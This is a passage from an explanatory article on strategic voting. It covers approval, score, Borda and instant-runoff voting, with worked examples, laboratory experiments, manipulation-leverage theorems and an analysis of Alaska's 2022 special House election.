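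The committee might try to remove the guesswork by agreeing on what an approval means. Weber's *Approval Voting* describes sincere voters as approving every candidate whose utility to them is above average. If Ines gives the three cities utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the average is 5.3, so she approves Athens and Berlin and loses Athens in the first situation. If she values Berlin at only 2, she approves Athens alone and gets Cairo in the second situation. Under any other formula, some voter would sometimes get a worse result than a different ballot would have given her.

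### What a wrong guess costs

Adding Berlin to a ballot for Athens can change the result only by making Berlin win. Ines then gets her second choice instead of her last if Cairo would otherwise have won, or instead of her first if Athens would have. Under plurality, a voter who switches from her favourite to her second choice can make her last choice win when her favourite would have won.

Approval voting also simplifies the calculation that Myerson and Weber applied to plurality. In the earlier example, a vote for Athens was worth 0.012 to Ines and a vote for Berlin 0.028. Under approval voting she can approve both, for a total of 0.040. She leaves Berlin out only if approving it has negative value, which happens when a close race between Athens and Berlin is likely enough. If that race had a 1% chance of being decisive and the Berlin–Cairo race only 0.1%, approving Berlin would be worth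 −0.017.

### Two, three or four levels of liking

The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn worked out how much honesty approval voting can guarantee. Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, call a ballot *admissible* if no other ballot does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. They prove that a voter's admissible ballots are those that include all her top candidates and none of her bottom ones. What follows from this depends on how many levels of liking she has:

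| Levels | Example | Admissible ballots | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Athens and Berlin are good, Cairo and Dakar are bad | Athens and Berlin | Honest approval is dominant |
| Three | Athens is best, Berlin and Cairo are equally acceptable, Dakar is bad | Athens, alone or with Berlin, Cairo or both | All four ballots are sincere, but she has to choose |
| Four | Athens, then Berlin, then Cairo, then Dakar | The same four | "Athens and Cairo" is insincere, because it skips Berlin |

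Like the median rule, approval voting cannot be manipulated when voters' preferences are restricted, in this case to two levels. If everyone has such preferences and votes honestly, no majority prefers another candidate to the winner.

Brams and Fishburn concluded that approval voting is the "most sincere and most strategyproof" system of its kind. They compared it only with systems in which voters mark names on a single ballot without ranking them, such as plurality or "vote for exactly two". Within that class, it is the only system that makes honesty a dominant strategy for every two-level preference, and also the only one that keeps all admissible ballots sincere for every three-level preference.

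Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, objected that two-level preferences are contrived and unlikely in practice. Without them, he argued, having several sincere ballots "almost begs voters to behave strategically". He was right that a voter with three levels has to consider how others will vote, and that telling her to "vote honestly" doesn't settle which ballot she should cast. But having several sincere ballots also lets her vote strategically without misrepresenting her preferences. A plurality voter has only one sincere ballot, so if a different ballot would serve her better, she has to vote insincerely to use it.

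### When it pays to skip a candidate

With four levels, an insincere ballot can be the best one, as in this adaptation of an example by Brams and Fishburn. Ines prefers Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo and Cairo to Dakar. Everyone else cares only about the continent, so Athens and Berlin will get equal numbers of approvals from them, and so will Cairo and Dakar. Ines can't tell which continent will be ahead, but she expects a lead of at least two votes. Suppose ties now go to the city *later* in the alphabet.

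| Ines approves | If Europe leads | If Africa leads |
|---|---|---|
| Athens | Athens | Dakar |
| Athens and Berlin | Berlin | Dakar |
| Athens, Berlin and Cairo | Berlin | Cairo |
| Athens and Cairo | Athens | Cairo |

Only the last ballot gets her the better city whichever continent leads, and that ballot is insincere. If she knew which continent would lead, a sincere ballot would work just as well.

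A voter who knows the other ballots and the tie-breaking rule never needs to cast an insincere ballot, however many candidates there are. *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style*, a page by an advocate of score voting, gives a short proof. The voter finds the best candidate her ballot could elect, then approves that candidate and everyone she likes better. None of those she likes better can win, or she would have picked one of them. The candidates she likes less get no help from her, so her pick wins.

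Uncertainty about how ties will be broken can again make an insincere ballot the best one. In an example from Endriss, the other voters have given Athens and Cairo nine approvals each, and Berlin and Dakar ten. If Ines approves Athens alone, every city except Cairo ties. If she approves Athens and Berlin, Berlin wins. If she approves Athens and Cairo, all four tie. The chair breaks ties by personal taste, and Ines thinks the chair is equally likely to put Athens first or to put Cairo first and Dakar second. If her utilities are 10 for Athens, 6 for Berlin, 5 for Cairo and 0 for Dakar, the four-way tie is worth 7.5 to her, Berlin 6 and the three-way tie 5, so she should approve Athens and Cairo but not Berlin, even though she prefers Berlin to Cairo. Endriss proves that when a fair lottery breaks ties, a voter who knows the other ballots and maximises expected utility always has a sincere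 ballot among her best.

In both examples, Ines needs one ballot to serve in two different situations. A voter can face this problem even when everyone anticipates everyone else's strategy. De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2005) constructed an equilibrium with three voters and four candidates in which two voters choose their ballots partly at random. As a result, the remaining voter's only best ballot approves her first and third choices but not her second. She values the candidates at 1,000, 867, 866 and 0, and skipping her second choice gains her only about 0.4 over her best sincere ballot.

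It is harder to say how often an insincere ballot helps the voter. The page on score voting reports a simulation in which voters had random utilities and approved any candidate whose utility was above the average for the candidates more likely to win. About 3% of voters cast an insincere ballot with four candidates, 7% with five and 30% with ten. These figures depend heavily on the assumed strategy, which requires voters to rank all the candidates by their chances of winning, even those with almost no chance.

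### Laslier's leader rule

A voter in a large election can usually manage with much less information. The French economist Jean-François Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, supposed that each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. Decisive ties are then very rare, but some are far rarer than others. For any trailing candidate, the likeliest tie is with the expected leader. For the leader, it is with the expected runner-up. A voter's best ballot follows from these comparisons:

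- Approve everyone you prefer to the expected leader.
- Approve the leader too if you prefer the leader to the expected runner-up.
- Approve nobody else.

Laslier published the result in 2009 as *The Leader Rule*. According to the eigenletter, a newsletter, Rob LeGrand had found the same rule independently in 2002. It never skips a candidate, so the ballot is always sincere. It also doesn't depend on how much better one candidate is than another, which made all the difference in the plurality calculation. Ines, choosing among three cities, would vote like this:

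| Expected leader | Expected runner-up | Ines approves |
|---|---|---|
| Athens | Berlin or Cairo | Athens |
| Berlin | Athens | Athens |
| Berlin | Cairo | Athens and Berlin |
| Cairo | Athens or Berlin | Athens and Berlin |

Laslier also proved that if everyone votes this way, the result matches their expectations, and there are no ties, then any Condorcet winner is elected. Each voter approves exactly one of the top two, so the leader's higher total means that a majority prefers the leader to the runner-up. Every other candidate's total is the number of voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. That total is smaller than the runner-up's, so it is less than half the electorate, and the leader therefore beats every other candidate head-to-head.

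This is a good result, but it depends on the model's neat order of likely ties, which a small committee may not have. De Sinopoli and colleagues give an example with three voters who each have a different favourite but share a second choice. That second choice is the Condorcet winner, meaning it would beat any other candidate head to head. If the voters reason strategically about each other, each approves only their favourite, and the Condorcet winner gets no votes.

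Different assumptions about polling errors can also change the advice. Suppose a poll gives Athens 100 votes, Berlin 80, Cairo 70 and Dakar 10, and Marta adores Cairo, slightly prefers Dakar to Berlin, and likes Athens least. Under the leader rule, she approves every city except Athens. But if errors are independent and equally large for every city, Dakar can catch up only if the poll is so wrong that all four cities are roughly level. Approving Dakar might then make Cairo lose, so she should leave Dakar out while still approving Berlin. Dakar has almost no chance of winning, so a mistake about whether to approve it would hardly matter.

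### Does approval or score voting escape the theorem?

Under *score voting*, also known as range voting, each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale and the highest total wins. Gibbard's own theorem, unlike the Gibbard–Satterthwaite version, isn't limited to rank-order ballots. Some supporters of score voting nevertheless say that Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply to it. *Range voting "Encourages honesty"?*, for example, presents the theorem as a result about rank-order ballots.

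Suppose Ines honestly scores Athens 10, Berlin 6 and Cairo 0. If the others' scores total 10 for Athens, 15 for Berlin and 0 for Cairo, her 6 is too high. Berlin beats Athens by 21 to 20, and she could have elected Athens by giving Berlin 0. If the others' scores total 0, 11 and 18 instead, her 6 is too low. Cairo beats Berlin by 18 to 17, and she could have elected Berlin by giving it 10.

The supporters still have a good argument, because with three candidates a voter never gains by scoring one candidate above another she likes better. An email headed *COMPLETION OF THE GIBBARD-SATTERTHWAITE VOTING IMPOSSIBILITY THEOREM* adds that this holds even if she is unsure about the other votes. So score and approval voting avoid a problem that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves for ranked rules without a dictator. With four or more candidates, a voter may have to reverse a preference, as the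 example of the two continents shows, but giving her favourite the top score is always safe.

The voter still has to guess, and under score voting she also has a reason to exaggerate. Smith (2005) shows that if each candidate's chances are hugely greater than the next one's, a ballot with only top and bottom scores is optimal or very nearly so. Score voting then becomes approval voting for voters who understand it, while voters who use the middle of the scale give up some influence.

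FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* makes a similar complaint about approval voting, calling it unacceptable that voters who approve only their favourite should gain an advantage over those who follow the ballot's suggestion to approve several candidates. Myerson and Weber's example of two liberals and a conservative shows the force and the limits of this complaint. If all the liberal voters approve both liberals, the totals are 60, 60 and 40. Either liberal's supporters can then elect their favourite by not approving the other liberal, but if both groups do this, the totals are 30, 30 and 40 and the conservative wins.

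Vote-splitting can still happen under approval voting, but it is easier to avoid because the two groups don't have to agree on one liberal. If they expect the conservative to lead, they should all approve both liberals, and then the conservative loses. The risk of a split is greatest when they are too confident that the conservative can't win.

### How many candidates do voters approve?

Brams and Fishburn cite an estimate, based on survey work, that approval voting would have elected Charles Goodell in New York's 1970 Senate race. Goodell, the liberal Republican who came last with 24% of the actual vote, would have received approval from about 59% of voters, against about 55% for each of his rivals. These figures imply that voters would have approved of roughly 1.7 candidates on average.

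Real elections have mostly produced lower numbers. In the March 2021 St. Louis mayoral primary, the magazine Reason reported 44,538 ballots and 69,607 votes for four candidates, or 1.56 per ballot. If every ballot had at least one mark, between 19% and 56% of voters approved more than one candidate. When Fargo, North Dakota, filled two city commission seats by approval voting in 2020, the Center for Election Science, which promotes the system, put the average at 1.8 in *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election Results and Voter Experience*, although some accounts give 2.3. Two years earlier, when voters could name at most two candidates, the average was already 1.6. Across the 38 races in the database approval.vote, the average is 1.3.

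These averages don't show why people voted as they did. Someone who marks one name may like only one candidate, may not have noticed that she could mark more, or may be following the leader rule with her favourite in front. A slightly better test is to add up the votes for the top two, which should total 100% if everyone follows the leader rule, since each voter then approves exactly one of them. In St. Louis, the two leaders had 57% and 46%, a total of 103%, according to the Center for Election Science's *St. Louis Voters Use New Approval Voting System in March Primary Election*. That is close to 100%, but the total would also be close to 100% if some people honestly liked both and about as many liked neither. The primary also sent two candidates to a runoff, so voters had different reasons for approving a second candidate than they would in an election with one winner.

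For score voting, *Range voting "Encourages honesty"?* relies on an exit poll from the 2004 US presidential election, in which about 26% of respondents used only the top and bottom scores. The page treats the other 74% as at least partly honest. They may well have been, but they had nothing to gain by exaggerating, because their answers couldn't affect who won.

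## The Borda count: easy to manipulate and easy to get wrong

Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates. With four candidates, a first place is worth 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0, and the candidate with the highest total wins. A voter can hurt her favourite's main rival by *burying* it, which means ranking it lower than she honestly would. Electors at the Institut did this when they voted by Borda's method. Score voting also lets a voter take points away from a rival, but under the Borda count those points must go to other candidates.

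### Three voters and four cities

Ines ranks the cities Athens, Berlin, Cairo, Dakar. Jonas and Lucy both rank them Berlin, Athens, Cairo, Dakar. Berlin wins by 8 points to 7 if everyone is honest, but Ines can change that by reporting Athens, Cairo, Dakar, Berlin:

| Ballots | Athens | Berlin | Cairo | Dakar | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | Berlin |
| Ines buries Berlin | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | Athens |
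| Jonas also buries Athens | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | Berlin |
| Jonas and Lucy both bury Athens | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | Berlin and Cairo tie |

The first two rows are an example from Shah's lecture slides. In the last two, Jonas and Lucy retaliate by reporting the ranking Berlin, Cairo, Dakar, Athens. If only one of them did this, Berlin would win again. When both do it, Cairo ties with Berlin, and if the tie-breaking rule favours Cairo, the committee will meet in a city that all three members actually rank third.

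Cairo gained three points even though nobody wanted to help it, because each of the three voters had to give the points they withheld from a rival to another option.

### When lowering a rival pays

Suppose there are m candidates and y is winning, but a voter prefers x. She ranks x in place i and y in place j, so her honest ballot gives x an advantage of j − i points over y. The largest advantage any ballot can give is m − 1 points, with x first and y last. By misreporting she can therefore improve x's position against y by at most

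(m − 1) − (j − i) points.

If y's lead is larger than this, she can't elect x. If it is exactly this large, the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. Since j − i is at least 1, a single dishonest ballot can make up at most m − 2 points between two candidates.

She also has to make sure that no third candidate overtakes x. She does best to put x first and then rank the other candidates from worst-performing to best-performing. Ines needed to make up one point and could make up two. She would have been slightly safer reporting Athens, Dakar, Cairo, Berlin, since Dakar had no points from the other voters and Cairo had two.

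This recipe is quick to carry out, even with many candidates. Shah lists the Borda count among the rules for which finding a manipulation for a single voter is not *NP-hard*. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

Ines will find it harder to get the information she needs than to work out how to fill in her ballot. A plurality voter can often manage with the names of the two front-runners, but Ines needs to know the candidates' totals to within a point or two, including the totals of those she is about to help. In an election with 1,000 voters and four candidates, the voters hand out 6,000 points, and one voter can overturn a lead of at most two points. She will normally need other people to use the same strategy if she is to change the result.

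### Too many imitators

*Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2013) shows how that can go wrong in an election with four voters. Ines and Jonas rank Athens first, Berlin second and Cairo third. Karim's order is Berlin, Cairo, Athens, and Lucy's is Cairo, Berlin, Athens. A city gets 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third, and ties go to the city that comes first in the alphabet.

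| Who buries Berlin | Athens | Berlin | Cairo | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 5 | 3 | Berlin |
| Ines or Jonas | 4 | 4 | 4 | Athens, on the tie-break |
| Ines and Jonas | 4 | 3 | 5 | Cairo |

Either Ines or Jonas can elect Athens by voting strategically, but if both try, they get their last choice. Each would like the other to do it, and if Ines is confident that Jonas will, her best ballot is an honest one.

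Slinko and White call this *overshooting*. It can happen on a larger scale too. In their example with 94 voters, honest ballots give Athens 96 points, Berlin 99 and Cairo 87. According to Slinko and White (2008), in an earlier version of *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, 17 of the voters rank the cities Athens, Berlin, Cairo. Each of them who buries Berlin moves one point from Berlin to Cairo:

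| Number who bury Berlin | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Berlin |
| 3 | Athens and Berlin tie |
| 4 to 8 | Athens |
| 9 | Athens and Cairo tie |
| 10 to 17 | Cairo |

These voters all have the same preferences and information, so any argument that persuades one of them to bury Berlin should persuade the other 16. If all 17 buried Berlin, Cairo would win. If each of them instead tossed a coin to decide whether to bury Berlin, Athens would win outright about 49% of the time and Cairo about 31%, and in nearly all other cases the two would tie.

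### Too few imitators

The opposite mistake is *undershooting*, which under the Borda count requires at least four candidates. Slinko and White's example has 41 voters and five candidates, so Edinburgh is added here as the fifth city. Honest ballots give Berlin 110 points, Cairo 109 and Athens 102, with the other two far behind. Ten voters rank the cities Dakar, Athens, Berlin, Edinburgh, Cairo. Dakar can't win, so they consider reporting Athens, Dakar, Edinburgh, Berlin, Cairo instead. Each ballot changed this way gives Athens one more point and Berlin one fewer.

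If eight or more of them do this, Athens, their second choice, wins instead of Berlin, their third. If only two to six do it, Berlin falls behind Cairo, their last choice, before Athens catches up, and Cairo wins. The group does well here if everybody joins in, but in the 94-voter election that would backfire badly. A voter who has heard only that "people like us are voting strategically" can't tell which kind of election she is in.

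### Safe strategic votes

Slinko and White call a strategic vote *safe* if it may help the voter but can't harm her, however many like-minded voters copy it. In the 94-voter election, a different group can cast one. Fifteen voters rank Athens first, Cairo second and Berlin last, and Berlin is about to win. If at least 13 of them put Cairo first, Cairo wins; otherwise Berlin still wins. The change can't harm them because Berlin is already their worst result. Slinko and White also consider a vote for Gore by a Nader supporter in 2000 safe.

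The definition assumes that everyone outside the group votes honestly, and the guarantee can fail if they don't. Suppose five of the 17 voters from before bury Berlin, which puts Athens, the favourite of the 15, ahead of Berlin by 96 points to 94. If three of the 15 now make their "safe" switch, their second choice, Cairo, wins with 95 points to Berlin's 94 and Athens's 93.

Slinko and White prove that under every rule for ranked ballots that has at least three candidates, lets each of them win in some profile and has no dictator, there is a profile in which a voter can gain by a misreport of her own that is safe even if others imitate her. This extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which guarantees a profitable misreport but leaves open whether imitators could make it backfire.

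Part of the proof turns an unsafe vote into a safe one by changing the electorate. In the 41-voter election, suppose that six of the ten Dakar supporters sincerely hold the ranking they were going to fake. Cairo then leads Athens by 109 to 108. If one of the remaining four switches to that ranking, Athens ties Cairo and wins the alphabetical tie-break. Any further switches put Athens ahead, so the switch is now safe. Cases of overshooting take more work because the last voters to join cause the damage.

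In some profiles, though, every manipulation is unsafe. The 2008 version of Slinko and White's paper includes an 80-voter example under a scoring rule that is related to the Borda count but awards 3, 1 and 0 points.

### What people did in the laboratory

The economists Sebastian Kube and Clemens Puppe tested whether people manipulate the Borda count when someone hands them the information they need. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, describe elections they ran at the University of Bonn in 2006, with 144 participants voting in committees of three on four options. They paid each voter according to which option won, so they knew everyone's preferences. With the options renamed as cities, the preferences were:

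| | Informed voter | Second voter | Third voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Athens | Berlin | Cairo |
| Second | Berlin | Athens | Berlin |
| Third | Cairo | Cairo | Athens |
| Fourth | Dakar | Dakar | Dakar |

Kube and Puppe used 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, which elects the same winners as 3, 2, 1 and 0. Honest ballots give Berlin 10 points, Athens 9, Cairo 8 and Dakar 3. The informed voter can make Athens win by reporting the ranking Athens, Dakar, Cairo, Berlin. Athens then has 9 points, Berlin and Cairo have 8 each, and Dakar has 5.

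The other two voters knew only their own preferences. In half the sessions, the informed voter knew the others' preferences but voted at the same time as they did. In the other half, she also saw their ballots before filling in hers. Kube and Puppe ran each version with two pay schemes, one in which a win for Athens paid all three voters equally and one in which a win for Berlin did. Each participant took each role once and learned the results only at the end.

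| | Informed voter knew preferences only | Informed voter also saw the ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated when she had the opportunity | 11.1% and 16.7% | 50% and 52.4% |
| Average earnings in that role | €3.28 and €2.68 | €3.61 and €3.53 |

The two figures in each cell are for the two pay schemes. The choice of pay scheme did not significantly affect how often people manipulated, but seeing the ballots had a large effect.

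When voters could see the ballots, Kube and Puppe counted a manipulation only if it produced a better result, so it always paid. About half of the participants who could have manipulated didn't. When voters knew only their colleagues' preferences, Kube and Puppe counted ballots that would have elected Athens if both colleagues had been honest. They report earnings for everyone in this role together, which makes it harder to tell whether manipulation paid. If all three voters had always been honest, the informed voter would have earned €2.70, so knowing preferences alone was worth €0.58 under one pay scheme and nothing under the other.

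Voters who hadn't seen the ballots probably had good reason to be reluctant. Burying Berlin leaves Athens only one point ahead of two rivals, and Cairo wins if the second voter swaps Athens and Cairo on his ballot. Success was worth 5 thalers, the laboratory currency, and failure cost at least 6, so a voter would want to be at least 55% sure that burying would work. Among uninformed participants, about 75% of ballots were sincere in the first round, leaving out those who said they had chosen at random, and 63% were sincere overall. If the other two voters chose independently, the chance that both were honest was about 56% using the first-round figure and 40% using the overall figure. These estimates are rough, since some dishonest ballots would have done no harm, but they suggest that burying was not clearly worth the risk.

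In 47% of cases, these voters misreported their preferences in a different way, by putting Berlin, their second choice, first. If the other voters are honest, this gives Berlin 11 points and a lead of three, enough to survive a mistake. Kube and Puppe call this "satisficing", or settling for an acceptable result. One participant explained that the second-best option was already getting many points from the others, and that they wanted to avoid the bottom two.

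In 2008, Kube and Puppe ran a further experiment to test whether the uninformed voters had lied to protect themselves against an informed colleague. This time, all 96 participants were new and knew only their own preferences. About 73% of those in the two previously uninformed roles voted sincerely, almost the same share as before. Several participants' answers suggested that, having come to take part in an experiment, they wanted to do something more interesting than report their preferences.

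Kube and Puppe treat a manipulation rate of one half as an upper limit for real elections because those are more complicated. That seems too confident. Their participants had about €1.50 to gain and no chance to learn from earlier results, while members of a real committee may care a great deal about the outcome and vote together for years. The experiment is better evidence that uncertainty about how others will vote deters people from manipulating, even when they know everyone's preferences. It also fits the results of *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi 2015), which compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda count in the laboratory. Participants cast the fewest sincere ballots under the Borda count, and also the fewest ballots that were their best reply.

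### How many honest votes is a lie worth?

Instead of burying a rival, a voter could drive neighbours who share her preferences to the polling station. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) uses this alternative to compare voting rules. It measures how many extra honest copies of a voter's ballot are needed to guarantee her a result at least as good as her best misreport would, even if more copies are added. A rule's *manipulation leverage* is the number needed in the worst possible profile.

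Here is their four-candidate example with 13 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (Ines) | Athens, Berlin, Cairo, Dakar |
| 1 | Dakar, Athens, Berlin, Cairo |
| 3 | Berlin, Cairo, Dakar, Athens |
| 3 | Cairo, Dakar, Athens, Berlin |
| 5 | Dakar, Cairo, Berlin, Athens |

Under the Borda count, Dakar beats Cairo by 27 points to 26. Ines prefers Cairo to Dakar, and she can elect Cairo by reporting the ranking Cairo, Athens, Berlin, Dakar, which gives Cairo two more points and a 28–27 win. Adding copies of her honest ballot would also help Cairo, since each gives Cairo one point and Dakar none. One extra copy produces a 27–27 tie, and two produce the same 28–27 win as the false ranking.

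Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the city with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining city on that ballot. Honest ballots again elect Dakar, and the same lie again elects Cairo. This time, adding two copies of Ines's honest ballot does not change the winner. If ties go against her, Dakar keeps winning until she has brought 12 people who share her ranking, which gives Athens a majority of first places. She therefore needs almost as many extra honest ballots as there were voters in the original election to defeat Dakar, which her one dishonest ballot did alone.

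With n voters and m candidates, Berker and colleagues obtain these values:

| Rule | Manipulation leverage | With 4 candidates and 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 5,000 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 10,000 |

The Borda result follows from the limit on how far one ballot can shift the scores. By lying, a voter can make up at most m − 2 points between the candidate her lie elects and the honest winner. She prefers that candidate to the honest winner, so each extra copy of her honest ballot makes up at least one point, and m − 2 copies close the gap. The copies can't elect anyone she likes less than the honest winner, because they give any such candidate fewer points than they give the winner.

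Under plurality, there is no such steady exchange rate between a strategic ballot and extra honest ones. Suppose six people vote for Berlin, six vote for Cairo, and Ines votes for Athens, with ties favouring Cairo over Berlin and Berlin over Athens. Cairo wins, but Ines can elect Berlin by switching her vote to it. Extra honest ballots for Athens don't help Berlin, and they change the result only if there are at least six, enough for Athens to win.

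Some rules are worse than either. Suppose each voter gives one point to every candidate except her last choice. If everyone ranks Athens first and Berlin second, both get a point from every ballot, so they tie and the tie-breaking rule may pick Berlin. A voter can elect Athens by ranking Berlin last, but adding more copies of her honest ballot would not break the tie.

### Nothing reasonable does better for every electorate

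Plurality can have lower leverage than the Borda count when a small committee chooses among many candidates. With five voters and six cities, plurality's leverage is 2, while the Borda count's can be as high as 4. But plurality's leverage grows with the number of voters. Some undiscovered rule might have a bound that is smaller than m − 2 and doesn't grow with the electorate.

Berker and colleagues prove that the Borda count has the lowest possible manipulation leverage among rules that treat all voters equally and let every candidate win in some profile. If such a rule's leverage is at most K for every size of electorate, then K is at least m − 2, where m is the number of candidates. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already ruled out a leverage of zero for these rules when there are three or more candidates. The new theorem shows that the unavoidable advantage of lying grows with the number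 of candidates.

The condition that every candidate can win is necessary. Without it, a rule could discard all but three fixed candidates and apply the Borda count to those, which would give it a leverage of 1 however many names are on the ballot. The proof considers elections so close that tiny changes to the ballots could elect any of the m candidates, and shows that a bound below m − 2 would impose contradictory requirements on the rule there.

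Because its bound is fixed, the Borda count also makes honesty a dominant strategy when every voter may choose between one dishonest ballot and an honest ballot with m − 2 extra copies. Under plurality or instant runoff, no number of copies guarantees that everyone stays honest. Suppose the first of three voters ranks Athens > Berlin > Cairo, the second Berlin > Cairo > Athens, and the third Cairo > Athens > Berlin. If all three are honest and each receives k extra copies, whichever city wins is some voter's last choice. If Cairo wins, the first voter can give up her copies and submit the second voter's ranking instead. Berlin then wins with k + 2 first places to Cairo's k + 1.

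None of this conflicts with Gibbard's theorem. To make such an offer, a committee would have to know which ballots were honest, and a game form can't depend on that.

### Easy to manipulate, but only by a little

The Borda count's low leverage is compatible with its reputation for being easy to manipulate. Leverage measures how much the best lie can achieve, not how often a voter would benefit from lying or how hard it is to find a lie that works. Voters may often have the opportunity to manipulate the result and easily work out how, even though each dishonest ballot moves only a few points.

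Other measures can disagree in the same way. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, call a misreport "safe" if it can't hurt the voter, however the people whose ballots she doesn't know vote. They count how many other ballots she must know to have a safe misreport that might also help her. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, applies this measure to a rule that keeps the status quo unless everyone names the same alternative. Among rules that use only first choices, treat voters equally and let every candidate win, this rule has the fewest manipulable profiles when there are more voters than candidates. Yet a voter may need to know only one other ballot to manipulate it safely. For example, a meeting might stay in Prague unless all five members name the same other city. Ines's favourite is Athens, but she knows that Jonas has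 named Berlin, so Athens can't win. If she prefers Berlin to Prague, she can name Berlin without risk.

The Borda count's low leverage also involves a tradeoff, since the rule can reject a majority's first choice. Suppose three voters rank the cities Athens, Berlin, Cairo and two rank them Berlin, Cairo, Athens. Berlin wins by 7 points to 6, although a majority ranks Athens first. Berker and colleagues show that with an odd number of voters, any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2. A committee that wants such a rule has to accept that one dishonest vote can sometimes outweigh many honest ones.

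With three candidates, adding one honest voter with the same preferences is always enough to match a Borda voter's best lie, but lying can be riskier. In the 94-voter election, Athens wins if four voters bury Berlin, and also if four extra voters with the same preferences vote honestly. If ten voters bury Berlin, Cairo wins, whereas ten extra honest voters would elect Athens with 116 points to Berlin's 109 and Cairo's 87.

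## Instant-runoff voting: Alaska's 2022 special election and the difficulty of finding the right ballot

Instant-runoff voting, also known as ranked-choice voting, counts each ballot only for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and recounts, repeating until someone has a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate.

Instant-runoff voting removes one common reason for strategic voting. A voter can rank a hopeless favourite first without giving up her say between the front-runners, as she would under plurality voting, because her ballot moves to her second choice when the favourite is eliminated. She also can't help her favourite by ranking a rival insincerely low, because her lower rankings have no effect while the favourite is still in the race. But Gibbard's theorem still applies to instant-runoff voting with a fixed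 tie-breaking rule, and Alaska's first statewide election under the system was nearly a textbook example of the theorem.

### Peltola, Palin and Begich

In August 2022, Alaskans elected a successor to Don Young, their member of the US House of Representatives, who had died in March. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, the former governor Sarah Palin and the businessman Nick Begich. The Alaska Division of Elections' *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022) includes the cast vote record, a file with the rankings on every scanned ballot. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, used it to count the ballots of each kind:

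| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Nobody second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

Begich had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,053 moved to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, and the other 11,290 dropped out of the count because they ranked neither. Peltola then beat Palin 91,266 to 86,026. According to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026), she was the first Democrat to win a statewide election in Alaska in nearly fifteen years.

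The second choices of Peltola's and Palin's supporters were never counted. If they had been used to compare the candidates head-to-head, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618, so he was the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, knew of only one earlier American instant-runoff election that the Condorcet winner had lost, the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont.

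### How many voters could have changed the result?

The people with most reason to regret their votes were the 34,049 who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last. Their honest ballots helped to eliminate Begich, and they got their last choice. Suppose that k of them had compromised by putting Begich first. Palin would have had 58,973 − k first places and Begich 53,810 + k. For Begich to stay in the race, k had to be more than half of the 5,163 votes between them:

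| Number who put Begich first | Palin | Begich | Goes out | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58,973 | 53,810 | Begich | Peltola |
| 1 | 58,972 | 53,811 | Begich | Peltola |
| 2,581 | 56,392 | 56,391 | Begich | Peltola |
| 2,582 | 56,391 | 56,392 | Palin | Begich |
| 34,049 | 24,924 | 87,859 | Palin | Begich |

So 2,582 voters, about one in thirteen of this group, could have elected Begich by acting together, but no single voter in this election could have gained by misreporting their preferences. A single ballot can change the gap between two candidates by at most two votes, and the closest gaps that mattered were 5,163 in the first round and 5,240 in the last.

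Compromising was also safe in Slinko and White's sense. If too few voters had done the same, the result would not have changed, and any larger number would have elected Begich.

They could even have done better by staying home. If 5,164 of them had not voted, Palin would have finished one vote behind Begich, who would then have beaten Peltola by 82,695 to 79,451. Graham-Squire and McCune call this a *no-show paradox* and believe it is the first documented case in an American instant-runoff election.

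These calculations assume the ballots were sincere, which nobody can check. They also use information available only after the election. For this reason, *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) interprets a group's ability to overturn a result as a measure of regret after an honest vote, not of what voters could have planned.

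### What the polls told voters

Alaskans had some useful information beforehand. Alaska Survey Research's *Alaska Political Opinion Survey* (2022) questioned 1,201 likely voters in early July. It put Peltola at 40%, Begich at 31% and Palin at 29%, and showed Begich beating Peltola by 57% to 43% once Palin was eliminated. KCAW's *Statewide opinion poll shows Palin sinking in race for Congress* (2022) reported that the firm released the results on 7 July, nearly six weeks before the election. Ivan Moore, who ran the survey, told the Juneau Empire that Peltola would narrowly beat Palin.

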